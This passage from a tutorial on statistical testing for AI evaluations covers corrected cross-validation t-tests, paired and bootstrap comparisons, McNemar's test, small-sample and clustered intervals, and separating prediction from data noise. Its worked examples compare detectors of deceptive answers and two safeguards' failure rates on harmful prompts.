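with $J-1$ degrees of freedom. It needs no training beyond the cross-validation itself.

The formula also works for a single detector, with scores in place of differences. In the earlier example, the scores from the five folds have a standard deviation of 4.0 percentage points. Treating the folds as independent gives a 95 percent interval of 85 ± 4.9 percent. The correction replaces $1/5$ with $1/5 + 40/160$ and widens the interval to 85 ± 7.4 percent.

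### Two detectors of deceptive answers

Suppose the team compares a second detector with the first on the same 200 responses, using ten repetitions of ten-fold cross-validation. That makes 100 splits, each with 180 responses for training and 20 for testing. The second detector's accuracy is higher by 0.02 on average, and the differences have a standard deviation of 0.03.

Without the correction, the standard error is $0.03/\sqrt{100} = 0.003$ and $t$ is 6.7. A result that extreme would occur by chance less than once in ten million experiments. With the correction,

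$$t = \frac{0.02}{0.03\sqrt{\dfrac{1}{100}+\dfrac{20}{180}}} = \frac{0.02}{0.0104} \approx 1.9,$$

and p is about 0.058. The 95 percent interval runs from −0.1 to +4.1 percentage points, where the uncorrected one ran from 1.4 to 2.6.

The corrected answer is more believable. An advantage of 0.02 on 200 responses means the second detector gets about four more right than the first, and a difference that small is not overwhelming evidence, even if the data are shuffled ten times.

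In the next table, only the number of repetitions varies, while the average and standard deviation of the differences stay fixed. The false positive rates assume normally distributed differences and a correlation of exactly 0.1, the value the correction uses for ten-fold splits.

| Repetitions of ten-fold cross-validation | Splits | Uncorrected t | False positive rate of the uncorrected test | Corrected t |
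|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2.1 | 15% | 1.45 |
| 10 | 100 | 6.7 | 57% | 1.92 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 21.1 | 85% | 1.99 |

The uncorrected $t$ grows with the square root of the number of splits, so a researcher could make any difference significant by running enough of them. The corrected $t$ can never exceed 2.0 here, however many splits the team makes. Extra splits shrink $1/J$ but leave $n_{te}/n_{tr}$ unchanged, because they average out only the variation due to how the 200 responses were divided. Reducing the variation due to which responses the team happened to collect requires more responses.

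(In this example the ceiling happens to lie just above the threshold for significance, so about 30 repetitions would bring p slightly below 0.05. Nobody should think better of the second detector on that account.)

Readers can use the formula to check published comparisons quickly. To be significant at the 5 percent level, a difference must exceed 1.86 times the standard deviation of the fold-by-fold differences after one five-fold run, 1.04 times after one ten-fold run, and 0.69 times after ten repetitions of ten-fold. In the last case, the uncorrected threshold is only 0.20 times. The check requires the paper to report the differences fold by fold, or their standard deviation. Separate standard deviations for the two detectors are not enough, because if each is 4 points, the standard deviation of the differences could be anything from 0 to 8 points, depending on whether the detectors do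 badly on the same folds.

### How the correction performed

Nadeau and Bengio tried five statistical tests on a standard collection of 20,000 images of letters. Each of their 500 datasets contained 300 letters, and the tests had a nominal false positive rate of 10 percent. Since the 5×2 test trains on half the data, they made every method train on 150 letters so that all the tests concerned the same quantity. The tests that use many splits then had only 30 letters in each test set and left the remaining 40 percent of the data unused.

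Nadeau and Bengio found that the uncorrected resampled t-test with 15 splits had a "ridiculously high" false positive rate. The corrected version and the 5×2 test both had rates near 10 percent. The 5×2 test had the least power, even though the other tests used 60 percent of the data, because it estimates the difference from one split while the others average over 15. When the corrected test was trained on nine tenths of the data, as it normally would be, its false positive rate was close to the nominal rate or slightly below it. Using more than 15 splits added little power.

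They also proposed a second test, the conservative Z, which estimates the variance without guessing $\rho$. It divides the dataset into two halves, runs the whole comparison separately in each, and takes half the squared difference between the two results. Because the halves share no examples, this estimate of the variance is unbiased, but it applies to smaller training sets. With 200 responses and test sets of 20, each half would train on 80 responses rather than 180. Nadeau and Bengio conjecture that results vary more when training sets are smaller, which would make the test conservative. It had about the same power as the corrected t-test but needs five to ten times as much additional computation, which is probably why later work tends to use the simpler correction.

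### Whether a second shuffle gives the same verdict

Bouckaert and Frank (2004), in *Evaluating the Replicability of Significance Tests for Comparing Learning Algorithms*, argue that even when a test has the right false positive rate, researchers should also consider how strongly its result depends on the random partition of the data. If the dependence is strong, the test has low replicability, and two teams comparing the same two algorithms on the same dataset can reach opposite conclusions because they partitioned the data differently. A team that favours one algorithm can also keep repartitioning the data until it gets the result it wants.

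Bouckaert and Frank measured the replicability of several popular tests, using standard algorithms and benchmark datasets. According to *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets* (Demšar, 2006), they found the 5×2 test unsatisfactory and settled on the corrected resampled t-test. This is unsurprising, because the numerator of the 5×2 statistic uses only one difference. In related work, Bouckaert found that replicability depends on how the data are split and which test is used, and advised against sign tests, which in their simplest form count how many splits each method wins and ignore the size of each win.

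In the comparison of the two detectors, a slightly larger average difference would have made the result significant. If another ten shuffles had given 0.021 instead of 0.020, with the same spread, the corrected $t$ would have been 2.01. More repetitions make such changes in significance rarer because they average over more shuffles.

A replicable test can still have too high a false positive rate. The uncorrected test with 1,000 splits would give nearly the same result every time anyone ran it on a given dataset, but for two equally good detectors that result would usually be a false positive.

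### The assumed correlation

The correction's weakness is that $\rho$ is assumed, not estimated from the data. Nadeau and Bengio acknowledge that the estimated variance will be too high if the assumed correlation is above the true one, and too low if it is below. If the true correlation in the detector example were 0.05 instead of the assumed 0.1, the correct $t$ would be 2.7, with p about 0.01. If it were 0.2, $t$ would be 1.3, with p about 0.19.

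The assumed correlation could be too low or too high. A detector's errors depend on which examples trained it, so an unrepresentative dataset affects all the splits at once, which raises the true correlation. But two detectors trained on different splits may disagree about the same test response, which lowers it. The assumed value has some theoretical support. Building on earlier work on large samples, Eve and colleagues show that it becomes exact as the dataset grows if the algorithm is stable and its error settles quickly enough.

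The correction also suits a single run of K-fold cross-validation less well than repeated random splits, because the test folds within one run never overlap. If errors did not depend on the training examples, the fold scores would be independent and the uncorrected formula would be right, while the correction would more than double the variance. So the interval of 85 ± 7.4 percent is probably too wide. With ten repetitions of ten-fold cross-validation, most pairs of splits come from different shuffles and their test folds do overlap, so under the same assumption the corrected variance is only about 10 percent too high.

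An alternative, the Bayesian correlated t-test, keeps the correction but computes a probability distribution for the true difference instead of a p-value. It starts from a prior that favours no particular difference and produces a t distribution centred on the observed average difference, with the corrected standard error as its scale. For the two detectors, it gives a 97 percent probability that the second is better. The team can also decide beforehand that a difference of less than one point is too small to matter. The probability is then 83 percent that the second detector is better by more than a point, 17 percent that the two are practically equal, and well below 1 percent that the first is better by more than a point. Many people will find these probabilities more useful than "p = 0.058", but errors in the assumed correlation affect both.

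Nested cross-validation estimates the uncertainty by training additional detectors. It sets one fold aside, runs a complete cross-validation on the other folds, and trains one detector on all of those folds. It then squares the difference between the cross-validation score and that detector's error on the fold set aside. This squared difference includes both the error of the cross-validation score and the noise from testing on a small fold. Because the detector was not trained on that fold, the ordinary formula for independent results gives the noise, and subtracting it leaves an estimate of how far off the cross-validation score tends to be. The procedure repeats these steps for every fold and for many shuffles of the data, then averages the results.

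The extra information comes from detectors trained on fewer examples, and strictly speaking the estimate applies to a dataset one fold smaller than the real one. Each shuffle of a ten-fold design can take up to 100 trainings, compared with ten for plain cross-validation. That is trivial for a simple classifier on a model's internal activations but infeasible for most fine-tuning of large models. The subtraction can also give a negative number when the dataset is small, so an estimate from few shuffles is unreliable.

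### Better scores and weak tests

The subtitle of Eve and colleagues' paper, "Cross-Validation Reduces Benchmarking Variance Surprisingly Well", may seem to contradict the earlier warnings. In their experiments, they take a small study set from a very large dataset and treat it as all the data a researcher has. They repeatedly split this set at random, holding out a fifth for testing each time. They then use a much larger part of the data, up to 600,000 examples, to measure each trained model's true error almost exactly. Comparing this with the small-sample score shows how far off the score was, and repeating everything on fresh study sets shows how much that gap varies.

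They express the benefit as a sample gain, the factor by which a single test set would have to grow to match the precision of the repeated splits. If the correlation were what Nadeau and Bengio assume, the gain could not exceed 5 with these splits, and most of it would come from the first few. After 200 splits of simulated data, two of the algorithms came close to that limit, with gains of 4.8 for ridge regression and 4.9 for an ensemble of randomised trees. But a small neural network reached 10, and a regression on randomly generated features reached 15. On real medical images and product reviews, gains reached up to about 11 after only 20 splits.

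The difference comes from how much the trained model changes from one split to the next. Nadeau and Bengio's approximation implies that every version of the model gets the same result on a given test example, so testing that example again adds no information. But models trained with an unstable algorithm often give different results on the same example, so each further test adds some information.

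The gain applies only to the noise from testing, because Eve and colleagues subtract each model's true error before computing it. This removes the variation caused by good or bad training data, which they note accounts for most of the covariance between the raw scores of different splits. A researcher who wants to know how well a training recipe does on average therefore gains less than a factor of 10 or 15 from extra splits.

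Their results on the tissue scans apply more directly to comparing two algorithms. The table compares DenseNet121 with a third classifier, WideResNet101_2, and each row summarises 50 study sets. DenseNet121 was truly better at every training size.

| Training images | True gap in accuracy | Right order with one split | Right order with 20 splits | Significant on the corrected t-test, 20 splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
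| 80 | 6.7 points | 70% | 100% | 6% |
| 240 | 2.5 points | 62% | 96% | 0% |
| 400 | 3.6 points | 72% | 100% | 10% |
| 640 | 4.0 points | 76% | 100% | 32% |

The row with 240 training images resembles the case of the two detectors, with 300 examples in all and a gap of 2.5 points. With twenty splits, the better classifier came first in 48 of 50 study sets, but the corrected test did not find a significant difference in any of them. The test had zero power in nine of the 14 comparisons in which the classifiers truly differed.

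Such low power suggests that the correction was too severe for these networks. If the average difference has the right sign 96 percent of the time and roughly follows a normal distribution, its true standard error is a little over half the true gap. A test that knew this standard error would find a significant difference about four times in ten, but the corrected test never found one. Most likely, the networks were unstable and the real correlation between splits was well below the assumed 0.2.

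Eve and colleagues also checked for false alarms by comparing each network with itself, using different splits of the same study set. The false-alarm rate averaged below 3 percent, under the nominal 5 percent. This check is lenient because a study set that suits a network suits it on both sides of the comparison. When two different networks are equally good on average, a particular study set may still suit one better than the other, and this is the chance difference a test most needs to account for.

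So the new results are compatible with the old warnings. Repeated splitting makes a score more accurate and a ranking more often right, while the theorem and the simulations concern how to estimate the score's accuracy from one dataset. Eve and colleagues could measure that accuracy only because they repeated the entire procedure on dozens or hundreds of fresh study sets, which a team with 200 labelled responses cannot do. For such a team, the detector with the higher average is still more likely to be the better one, even when the corrected test finds no significant difference.

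The number of splits worth computing depends on the algorithm. After three to five splits, a researcher can calculate how strongly two models' errors are correlated on the examples that both splits tested. Eve and colleagues multiply this correlation by the share of the data in each test set and call the result the redundancy. When it is high, further splits mostly repeat what the earlier ones showed. In 663 simulated set-ups, those with higher redundancy after three splits tended to gain less from further splits (a rank correlation of −0.81). Using the redundancy in place of the assumed correlation in the corrected t-test could make the test too lenient, because the redundancy leaves out the variation that comes from the training data.

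Apart from reducing noise, using more splits can change which algorithm comes first if one of them occasionally fails to train. Eve and colleagues trained two language models, BERT and XLM-RoBERTa, to predict star ratings from 3,000 reviews. XLM-RoBERTa won most individual splits, but its accuracy collapsed when training occasionally failed, which left its average about half a point below BERT's. BERT came first in only 24 percent of runs with a single split, but in 56 percent with 20 splits. A team that will train a detector once and check it before deployment might still prefer XLM-RoBERTa, since it would notice a collapse and train again, but a team that retrains automatically every week might not. The failures are visible in the scores of individual splits but not in the average.

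## Comparing two methods on the same prompts: paired tests and the bootstrap

Safeguards A and B are finished systems, so comparing them involves no overlapping training sets. The ordinary test gave B's 3-point advantage a standard error of 2.3 points, but it didn't account for both safeguards being tested on the same 300 prompts. A paired comparison does, and it reduces the standard error to 1.5 points without any new testing.

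The reason is an identity that holds for any two quantities:

$$\mathrm{Var}(A-B) = \mathrm{Var}(A) + \mathrm{Var}(B) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(A,B).$$

The ordinary test leaves out the last term. The covariance is positive if prompts that get past one safeguard tend to get past the other. When a test set happens to contain many such prompts, both failure rates go up, and the difference between them hardly changes.

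To calculate the covariance, the company has to go back to the individual results:

| | B fails | B holds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fails | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| A holds | 6 | 264 | 270 |
| Total | 21 | 279 | 300 |

If the failures of A and B were unrelated, both would fail on about 2 of the 300 prompts. In fact both fail on 15. For a single prompt, the covariance is the share of prompts on which both fail minus the product of the two failure rates, or 0.05 − 0.10 × 0.07 = 0.043. The standard error of the difference is therefore

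$$SE_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.0900 + 0.0651 - 2 \times 0.043}{300}} \approx 0.015.$$

Pairing removes 55 percent of the variance. To reach the same precision with unrelated sets of prompts, the company would have needed about 670 prompts for each safeguard.

Miller gives an equivalent recipe that also works when the judge grades harm on a scale. It subtracts B's score from A's on every prompt, then calculates the standard error of the average difference as for any other average. Here the differences are +1 on the 15 prompts where only A fails, −1 on the 6 where only B fails, and 0 on the rest.

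Each method's total failures are not enough to determine which standard error applies. In every row of the next table, A fails on 30 prompts and B on 21.

| Both fail | Only A fails | Only B fails | Standard error of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 21 | 2.4 points |
| 2 | 28 | 19 | 2.3 points |
| 15 | 15 | 6 | 1.5 points |
| 21 | 9 | 0 | 1.0 point |

In the first row the safeguards never fail on the same prompt, so the covariance is negative and the paired standard error is slightly larger than the ordinary one. It is still the right one to use. Miller asks papers to report paired differences with their standard errors, along with the correlation $r$ between the two sets of scores. With $r$ and the separate standard errors, a reader can calculate

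$$SE_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_B^2 - 2\,r\,SE_A\,SE_B}.$$

For A and B, $r$ is 0.56. When the two separate standard errors are equal, pairing multiplies the variance of the difference by $1-r$, so a correlation of 0.5 halves it. (Miller's own worked example puts the saving at a third, which looks like a slip in the arithmetic.)

Yeh (2000), in *More accurate tests for the statistical significance of result differences*, measured such correlations between programs that find grammatical relations in text. Two programs built on different principles had a median correlation of 0.38 over ten comparisons. Variants of a single program had a correlation of at least 0.5 in 37 of 40 comparisons. At a correlation of 0.8, a test that assumes independence needs a difference 2.24 times as large to reach the same significance. Pairing therefore matters most when a team compares two versions of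 one safeguard, where the differences are also likely to be small.

Pairing reduces only data noise. A prompt that is hard for both safeguards raises both scores, and this shared effect cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. The randomness in one system's answers is independent of the randomness in the other's, so pairing does not reduce prediction noise.

### The paired bootstrap

The bootstrap gives the same answer without a formula. The company can't collect thousands of new sets of 300 prompts to see how much the difference varies, so it treats the 300 it has as a stand-in for the population and draws new sets from those.

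1. Make a list with one row per prompt, and put both A's outcome and B's outcome in the row.
2. Draw 300 rows at random, returning each row to the list before drawing the next. Some prompts will come up two or three times, and more than a third won't come up at all.
3. Calculate A's failure rate minus B's in the rows drawn.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 10,000 times.
5. Sort the 10,000 differences and drop the lowest 250 and the highest 250. The range of the rest is a 95 percent confidence interval.

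For A and B this gives an interval from 0.0 to 6.0 points. B has the lower failure rate in about 97 percent of the resamples, A has the lower rate in about 2 percent, and the rest are ties.

The word "both" in step 1 is essential. If an analyst draws 300 outcomes for A and then separately draws 300 for B, A will get an unusually hard set of prompts in some rounds while B gets an easy one, which could not have happened in the real experiment. The interval then runs from about −1.3 to +7.3 points, and B comes out ahead in only 89 percent of rounds. This is essentially the same result as the ordinary test gives.

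For a plain failure rate, the bootstrap adds little to the standard-error formula, and Miller considers it unnecessary there. It is more useful for scores with no simple standard-error formula, such as a detector's F1 score, which combines the share of its alarms that are correct with the share of harmful outputs it catches.

Machine translation researchers faced this problem early. Their standard measure, BLEU, compares word sequences across the whole translated text with a human translation, so it isn't an average of scores for single sentences. Several papers alluded to using the bootstrap but didn't explain how. *Statistical Significance Tests for Machine Translation Evaluation* (Koehn, 2004) described the paired version and tested it.

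Koehn trained the same translation method on European Parliament proceedings in different languages, producing systems that translated into English with varying success. Koehn treated each system's score on 30,000 sentences as its true score, then divided the sentences into 100 tests of 300 each and used the bootstrap to compute a confidence interval for each test. For the Spanish system, 97 of the 100 intervals contained the true score.

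The paired tests detected the larger difference between systems more often than the smaller one. The Spanish system was truly better than the Danish one by 2.0 BLEU points, and 65 of the 100 tests detected this. The Portuguese system was better than the Danish one by only 0.5 points. Twelve tests detected that difference, one favoured the Danish system, and the other 87 were inconclusive. Across nine pairs of systems and several test sizes, conclusions with a stated confidence of 95 to 97.9 percent were correct 98 percent of the time.

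All nine pairs of systems really differed, so the experiment could not show how often the method picks a winner between two equally good systems. Koehn's rule declares a winner when either system leads in at least 95 percent of resamples, which would happen about 10 percent of the time if the two were equally good. B beats A by this rule, but falls just short of the 97.5 percent of resamples that a two-sided test at the usual 5 percent level requires.

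### A dispute about the bootstrap's reliability

A year later, Riezler and Maxwell (2005), in *On Some Pitfalls in Automatic Evaluation and Significance Testing for MT*, reported that the bootstrap found differences too easily. They built essentially equal variants of one translation system and compared five pairs of them with both a bootstrap test and a permutation test, which shuffles the outputs between the two systems. The bootstrap gave p-values from 0.013 to 0.039, and the permutation test gave values about twice as large, from 0.025 to 0.079. Many later papers cited this as evidence against the bootstrap.

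*Randomized Significance Tests in Machine Translation* (Graham, Mathur and Baldwin, 2014) traces the bootstrap's lower p-values to the published pseudocode. The bootstrap procedure counted extreme results in one direction only, while the permutation procedure counted both. Doubling the bootstrap's p-values makes them almost the same as the others, and slightly higher in two of the five pairs.

They then ran their own comparison on the 23 systems entered in a 2012 translation contest, 12 of which translated from Spanish to English and 11 from English to Spanish. They used tens of thousands of human ratings to determine which conclusions were correct. For each of four automatic measures of quality, the paired bootstrap, a two-step bootstrap and the permutation test reached the same number of correct conclusions at the 5 percent level. With BLEU, all three tests were right for 80 percent of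 the Spanish-to-English pairs of systems but only 62 percent of the English-to-Spanish pairs, so the automatic measure limited accuracy more than the choice of test did. Safety comparisons rely on a judge in the same way, and a better significance test will not make up for a poor judge.

### McNemar's test and sign flips

Neither the 264 prompts on which both safeguards held nor the 15 on which both failed say anything about which is better. The evidence lies in the 21 discordant prompts, on which exactly one of them failed. If A and B were equally good, each discordant prompt would be as likely to go against A as against B, like the toss of a fair coin. McNemar's exact test calculates how often 21 tosses would split at least as unevenly as 15 to 6:

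$$p = 2\sum_{k=15}^{21}\binom{21}{k}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{21} = \frac{164{,}320}{2{,}097{,}152} \approx 0.078.$$

The sign-flip permutation test gives the same p-value. If the choice of safeguard makes no difference to a prompt's outcome, the labels A and B on its two outcomes are arbitrary. The analyst tosses a coin for each prompt, swaps the two outcomes if it lands heads, and recalculates the difference between the failure rates. The p-value is the share of many such rounds in which the difference is at least 3 points in either direction. As Yeh notes, prompts with equal outcomes need no shuffling. That leaves 21 prompts and 2,097,152 possible arrangements, of which 164,320 give a difference that large.

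When each outcome is either failure or success, the permutation test and McNemar's test are identical. The permutation test also handles graded harm scores and measures such as F1, which McNemar's test does not. With more than about 20 prompts to shuffle, trying every arrangement takes too long, so analysts draw arrangements at random. Riezler and Maxwell then calculate the p-value as $(c+1)/(R+1)$, where $c$ of the $R$ random arrangements were at least as extreme as the real result.

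Using the paired standard error seems to change the conclusion. The observed difference is 1.97 standard errors, which gives p ≈ 0.048 and a 95 percent interval from 0.02 to 5.98 points, barely excluding zero. The next table shows the results that common methods of analysis give for the same 300 prompts.

| Method | p-value |
|---|---|
| Ordinary test, ignoring the pairing | 0.19 |
| Paired standard error with a normal approximation | 0.048 |
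| McNemar's test with a normal approximation | 0.0495 |
| McNemar's mid-p test | 0.052 |
| McNemar's exact test | 0.078 |
| McNemar's approximation with continuity correction | 0.081 |

The exact test gives a high value because the number of failures can only change in whole steps. With 21 discordant prompts, a split of 15 to 6 gives 0.078, and the next possible split, 16 to 5, gives 0.027. A researcher who uses a threshold of 0.05 will therefore get a false positive only 2.7 percent of the time, which reduces the test's power. The mid-p test reduces this effect by counting only half the probability of the split that occurred.

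Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, calculated the false positive rates of these tests in 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs. At a nominal rate of 5 percent, the exact test's rate barely rose above 3 percent even with 100 pairs, and it was often half the nominal rate or less. The mid-p test never exceeded 5 percent. The normal approximation without continuity correction exceeded 5 percent in 29 percent of the scenarios, but never rose above 5.37 percent. They recommend the mid-p test, or the uncorrected approximation for researchers who can accept such small excesses, and advise against the exact test and the continuity correction. Their later comparison of 24 methods, *Recommended tests and confidence intervals for paired binomial proportions* (2014), again puts the mid-p test and the uncorrected approximation among the best.

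For A and B, the two recommended tests give p-values of 0.052 and 0.0495, on opposite sides of the threshold. That difference is too small to decide whether to adopt B. If the judge had called one of A's 15 separate failures harmless, the exact p-value would have been 0.115 and the approximate one 0.074. B is probably better, by anywhere from almost nothing to 6 points. The company should choose its test before it sees the results, so that it can't pick the p-value it likes.

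### Small test sets

The normal approximation relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), under which the average of independent results follows a bell curve more closely as the number of results grows. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) warn in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that many tests of language models are too small for this approximation to be reliable.

A simulation study used tests with 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. For each size, it drew 100 true success rates, spread evenly between 0 and 1, and generated 200 sets of results for each rate. With 100 questions, the standard 95 percent interval for one model contained the true rate only 92.5 percent of the time, and it did so less often with fewer questions. Bootstrap intervals also fell short of 95 percent. The bootstrap can't make up for a small sample because it only reuses the data already in that sample.

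The problem is clearest when the observed failure rate is 0% or 100%. If a safeguard stops all of 50 harmful prompts, the formula $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$ gives a standard error of zero, and every bootstrap resample also contains zero failures. The formula and the bootstrap therefore both give an interval of zero width, which wrongly implies that the safeguard is certain never to fail.

For a single failure rate, Bowyer and colleagues recommend either of two simple replacements. The Wilson interval includes every true rate that would be compatible with the observed one, using the standard error that would apply if that rate were true. With $z = 1.96$ and an observed rate $\hat p$, it is

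$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}.$$

For no failures in 50 prompts, the Wilson interval runs from 0 to 7.1 percent. For safeguard A, which had 30 failures in 300 prompts, it runs from 7.1 to 13.9 percent and the standard interval runs from 6.6 to 13.4 percent, so the choice between them hardly matters there.

The other replacement is a Bayesian interval, which starts by treating every failure rate from 0 to 100 percent as equally plausible and then updates on the results. After $k$ failures in $n$ prompts, the updated distribution is a beta distribution with parameters $k+1$ and $n-k+1$, and the interval covers its middle 95 percent. With no failures in 50 prompts, the upper limit is 7.0 percent.

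In simulated paired comparisons, all the non-Bayesian intervals they tried did badly on small tests. They recommend a Bayesian model that estimates both success rates and the correlation between them. In a simpler model that illustrates the idea, each prompt has one of four outcomes (both fail, only A fails, only B fails, neither fails), and the analyst starts by treating every combination of probabilities for the four as equally plausible. After the company's 300 prompts, the probability that B is better is 97 percent, and the 95 percent interval for its advantage begins just below zero. Both figures depend on the starting assumption.

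Bowyer and colleagues' warning is compatible with the good performance of McNemar's approximation in samples of 10 to 100 pairs, because the two studies examined different cases. Fagerland and colleagues calculated false positive rates for cases where the two success rates are equal. Bowyer and colleagues mostly averaged over true differences of every size, including success rates near 0 and 1, where the bell curve fits worst. When they set the two success rates equal, their Bayesian interval and the standard paired one had very similar coverage. So the approximation is safer for testing whether there is any difference than for estimating how large it is.

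They deliberately don't name a number of questions above which the theorem becomes trustworthy, but they say the standard methods work well with thousands. The company's 300 prompts are at the edge of the "few hundred" in their title. For a paired comparison, though, the number of discordant prompts is a better guide than the total number of prompts, and the company has only 21 discordant prompts.

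### Related prompts

All the methods so far assume that the 300 prompts are independent draws. Suppose instead that the testers wrote 60 harmful requests, each in five wordings. If B stops one wording of a request that A lets through, it will probably stop some of the other wordings too, so the five results carry less information than five unrelated ones.

Let each family contain $m$ prompts, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between the differences on two prompts in the same family. In the variance of an average, each prompt now contributes its own variance plus its covariance with the $m-1$ others in its family. The variance grows by a factor called the design effect:

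$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m-1)\rho.$$

With five wordings and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3, so the 300 prompts give as much precision as 100 independent ones. The standard error of the paired difference rises from 1.5 to 2.6 points, and the interval runs from about −2.2 to +8.2. Even a correlation of 0.1 would put zero inside the interval, which would then start at −0.5.

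When families differ in size, Miller's clustered standard error does the job directly from the data. For $n$ prompts in families labelled $c$, with $d_{ic}$ for the difference on prompt $i$ of family $c$ and $\bar d$ for the average difference, it is

$$SE_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c \Big(\sum_i (d_{ic}-\bar d)\Big)^2}.$$

The formula adds up the deviations within each family, then squares each sum. If the deviations in a family tend to have the same sign, the sums are larger and the standard error grows. If they are unrelated, they partly cancel and the result is close to the ordinary paired standard error.

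Miller calculated clustered standard errors for the scores of individual Anthropic models on three public tests. On DROP, which asks many questions about each passage of text, the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one. It was nearly twice the ordinary one on MGSM, which poses the same mathematics problems in ten languages, and only 10 percent larger on the reading test RACE-H. These ratios don't apply directly when comparing two methods, because pairing may remove some of the variation that prompts in a family share.

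Repeated answers to the same prompt are also related. A team that asks each of 300 prompts ten times has to average the ten results for each prompt before calculating a standard error, because treating them as results from 3,000 separate prompts would make the standard error far too small.

For the bootstrap, the analyst also has to draw 60 families with replacement, keeping each family's five wordings and both safeguards' outcomes together. Drawing 300 single prompts would break up the families and give the misleading 1.5 points again. In the permutation test, one coin toss has to decide whether to swap the two safeguards' outcomes for a whole family.

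Koehn's translation data show how much the selection of test items can affect scores. Consecutive sentences in a debate share a topic and a style. The Spanish system's score ranged from 21 to 37 across tests of 300 consecutive sentences, but only from 27 to 31 when each test drew its 300 sentences from all over the corpus.

In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) measured the effect with GSM-Symbolic, a current benchmark built from templates for school mathematics problems. Each template yields many variants with different names and numbers. Qiu had a small language model solve problems from 250 templates, then repeatedly drew tests of 100 problems, varying only how many templates the problems came from. All the intervals in the table are nominally 95 percent intervals for the model's score.

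| Templates × variants | Standard deviation of the score | Coverage of the ordinary interval | Coverage of the bootstrap over whole templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.7 points | 99% | 98% |
| 50 × 2 | 3.9 points | 92% | 97% |
| 20 × 5 | 6.6 points | 69% | 93% |
| 10 × 10 | 9.2 points | 51% | 85% |

The ordinary interval stayed about 13.5 points wide throughout, so its width did not reveal the problem. The correlation within templates was about 0.74, which gives a design effect of 7.7 for ten variants, so 100 problems provide about as much information as 13 independent ones. Going from five to ten variants of each template doubles the number of problems but reduces the standard deviation by only about 2 percent. Testers with a fixed budget therefore get more precise estimates by writing more templates and fewer variants of each.

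The last column also shows that with only ten templates, the family bootstrap's intervals contained the true value 85 percent of the time, because ten families are too few to show how much families vary. Bowyer and colleagues likewise found that clustered standard errors gave intervals with poor coverage on small tests. In their simulations, only a Bayesian model that allowed for the clusters did well.

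Qiu estimates the correlation from 15 other questions and widens the ordinary intervals by the square root of the design effect. For the share of problems solved at the first attempt, this brought coverage on the concentrated tests to between 93 and 98 percent, but for the share solved at least once in 16 attempts, coverage with ten templates was only 76 percent. A safety team that counts an attack as successful if any of many tries gets through is using a score of the second kind, and should not assume that this correction is enough.

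### Prompts that the test does not contain

Qiu's most extreme case used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 software projects. When all 40 tasks in a test came from one project, bootstrapping over whole projects gave an interval that never contained the true score. Every resample drew that same project, so the interval had no width.

The same thing happens less visibly with any kind of prompt that a test leaves out. If none of the company's 300 prompts is in Swahili, none of the 10,000 resamples will contain one, and an attack that unfolds over several messages cannot appear in a resample of single requests. As Riezler and Maxwell put it, the bootstrap assumes that the sample is a representative "proxy" for the population. The permutation test avoids that assumption because it only tests whether the two systems' results on the prompts in hand are distinguishable, so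 it does not by itself support a conclusion about other prompts.

Berg-Kirkpatrick, Burkett and Klein (2012), in *An Empirical Investigation of Statistical Significance in NLP*, examined how well a significant result predicts the winner on new text. According to reading-group notes by ÚFAL (2013), a linguistics institute in Prague, they found the significance levels well calibrated when the new text came from the same source as the test. As the new text became less similar, significance became a much weaker predictor. For programs that analyse sentence structure, only p-values below 0.00125 on *Wall Street Journal* articles reasonably predicted which program would do better on the Brown corpus, a more varied collection of American English. No such threshold is known for safeguards. If the company wants to know whether B is better in Swahili, it has to test both safeguards in Swahili.

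## Repeated runs: how far results move by chance

The paired standard error of 1.5 points for safeguards A and B combines prediction noise and data noise, so the company can't tell from it whether to collect more prompts or more answers to the prompts it has.

### Separating the two noises

Sida Wang's *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* separates them with the law of total variance. Write $A(x,\varepsilon)$ for the outcome of safeguard A on prompt $x$, with 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, where $\varepsilon$ stands for the randomness in the answer. Then

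$$\mathrm{Var}_{x,\varepsilon}[A] = \mathrm{Var}_x\big(\mathrm{E}_\varepsilon[A]\big) + \mathrm{E}_x\big(\mathrm{Var}_\varepsilon[A]\big).$$

The first term on the right, the data variance, measures how much the failure rate differs from prompt to prompt. The second, the prediction variance, measures how much the outcome varies on a single prompt, averaged over all prompts. The same identity holds for the difference between two safeguards.

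One answer per prompt isn't enough to tell the two apart, because a prompt that got through once might get through every time or only one time in ten. With $K$ answers per prompt, the calculation has three steps.

1. For each prompt, calculate the sample variance of its $K$ outcomes. A prompt with 2 failures in 5 answers has a sample variance of 0.4 × 0.6 × 5/4 = 0.3. The average over all prompts estimates the prediction variance.
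2. Calculate the variance of the prompts' failure rates. This overstates the data variance, because a rate from only $K$ answers is itself noisy.
3. Subtract the prediction variance divided by $K$. What remains estimates the data variance.

To compare two safeguards, the analyst applies step 2 to the difference between their failure rates on each prompt, then subtracts both prediction variances divided by $K$. Skipping the subtraction is a serious error because the same bias affects every prompt, so adding prompts doesn't remove it. Wang tested this on MATH500, a set of 500 math problems, with five answers per problem. Without the correction, the estimated data variance of a difference was typically off by 70 percent, even with 2,000 resampled problems.

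For safeguards A and B, the paired variance per prompt is 0.069. Suppose we estimate from repeated answers that 0.045 of this is prediction variance and 0.024 is data variance. Averaging five answers per prompt would then reduce the standard error of the difference from 1.5 to 1.1 points, and averaging ten would reduce it to 1.0. More answers could not reduce it below 0.9, because the remaining error comes from having only 300 prompts.

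### The pattern in capability tests

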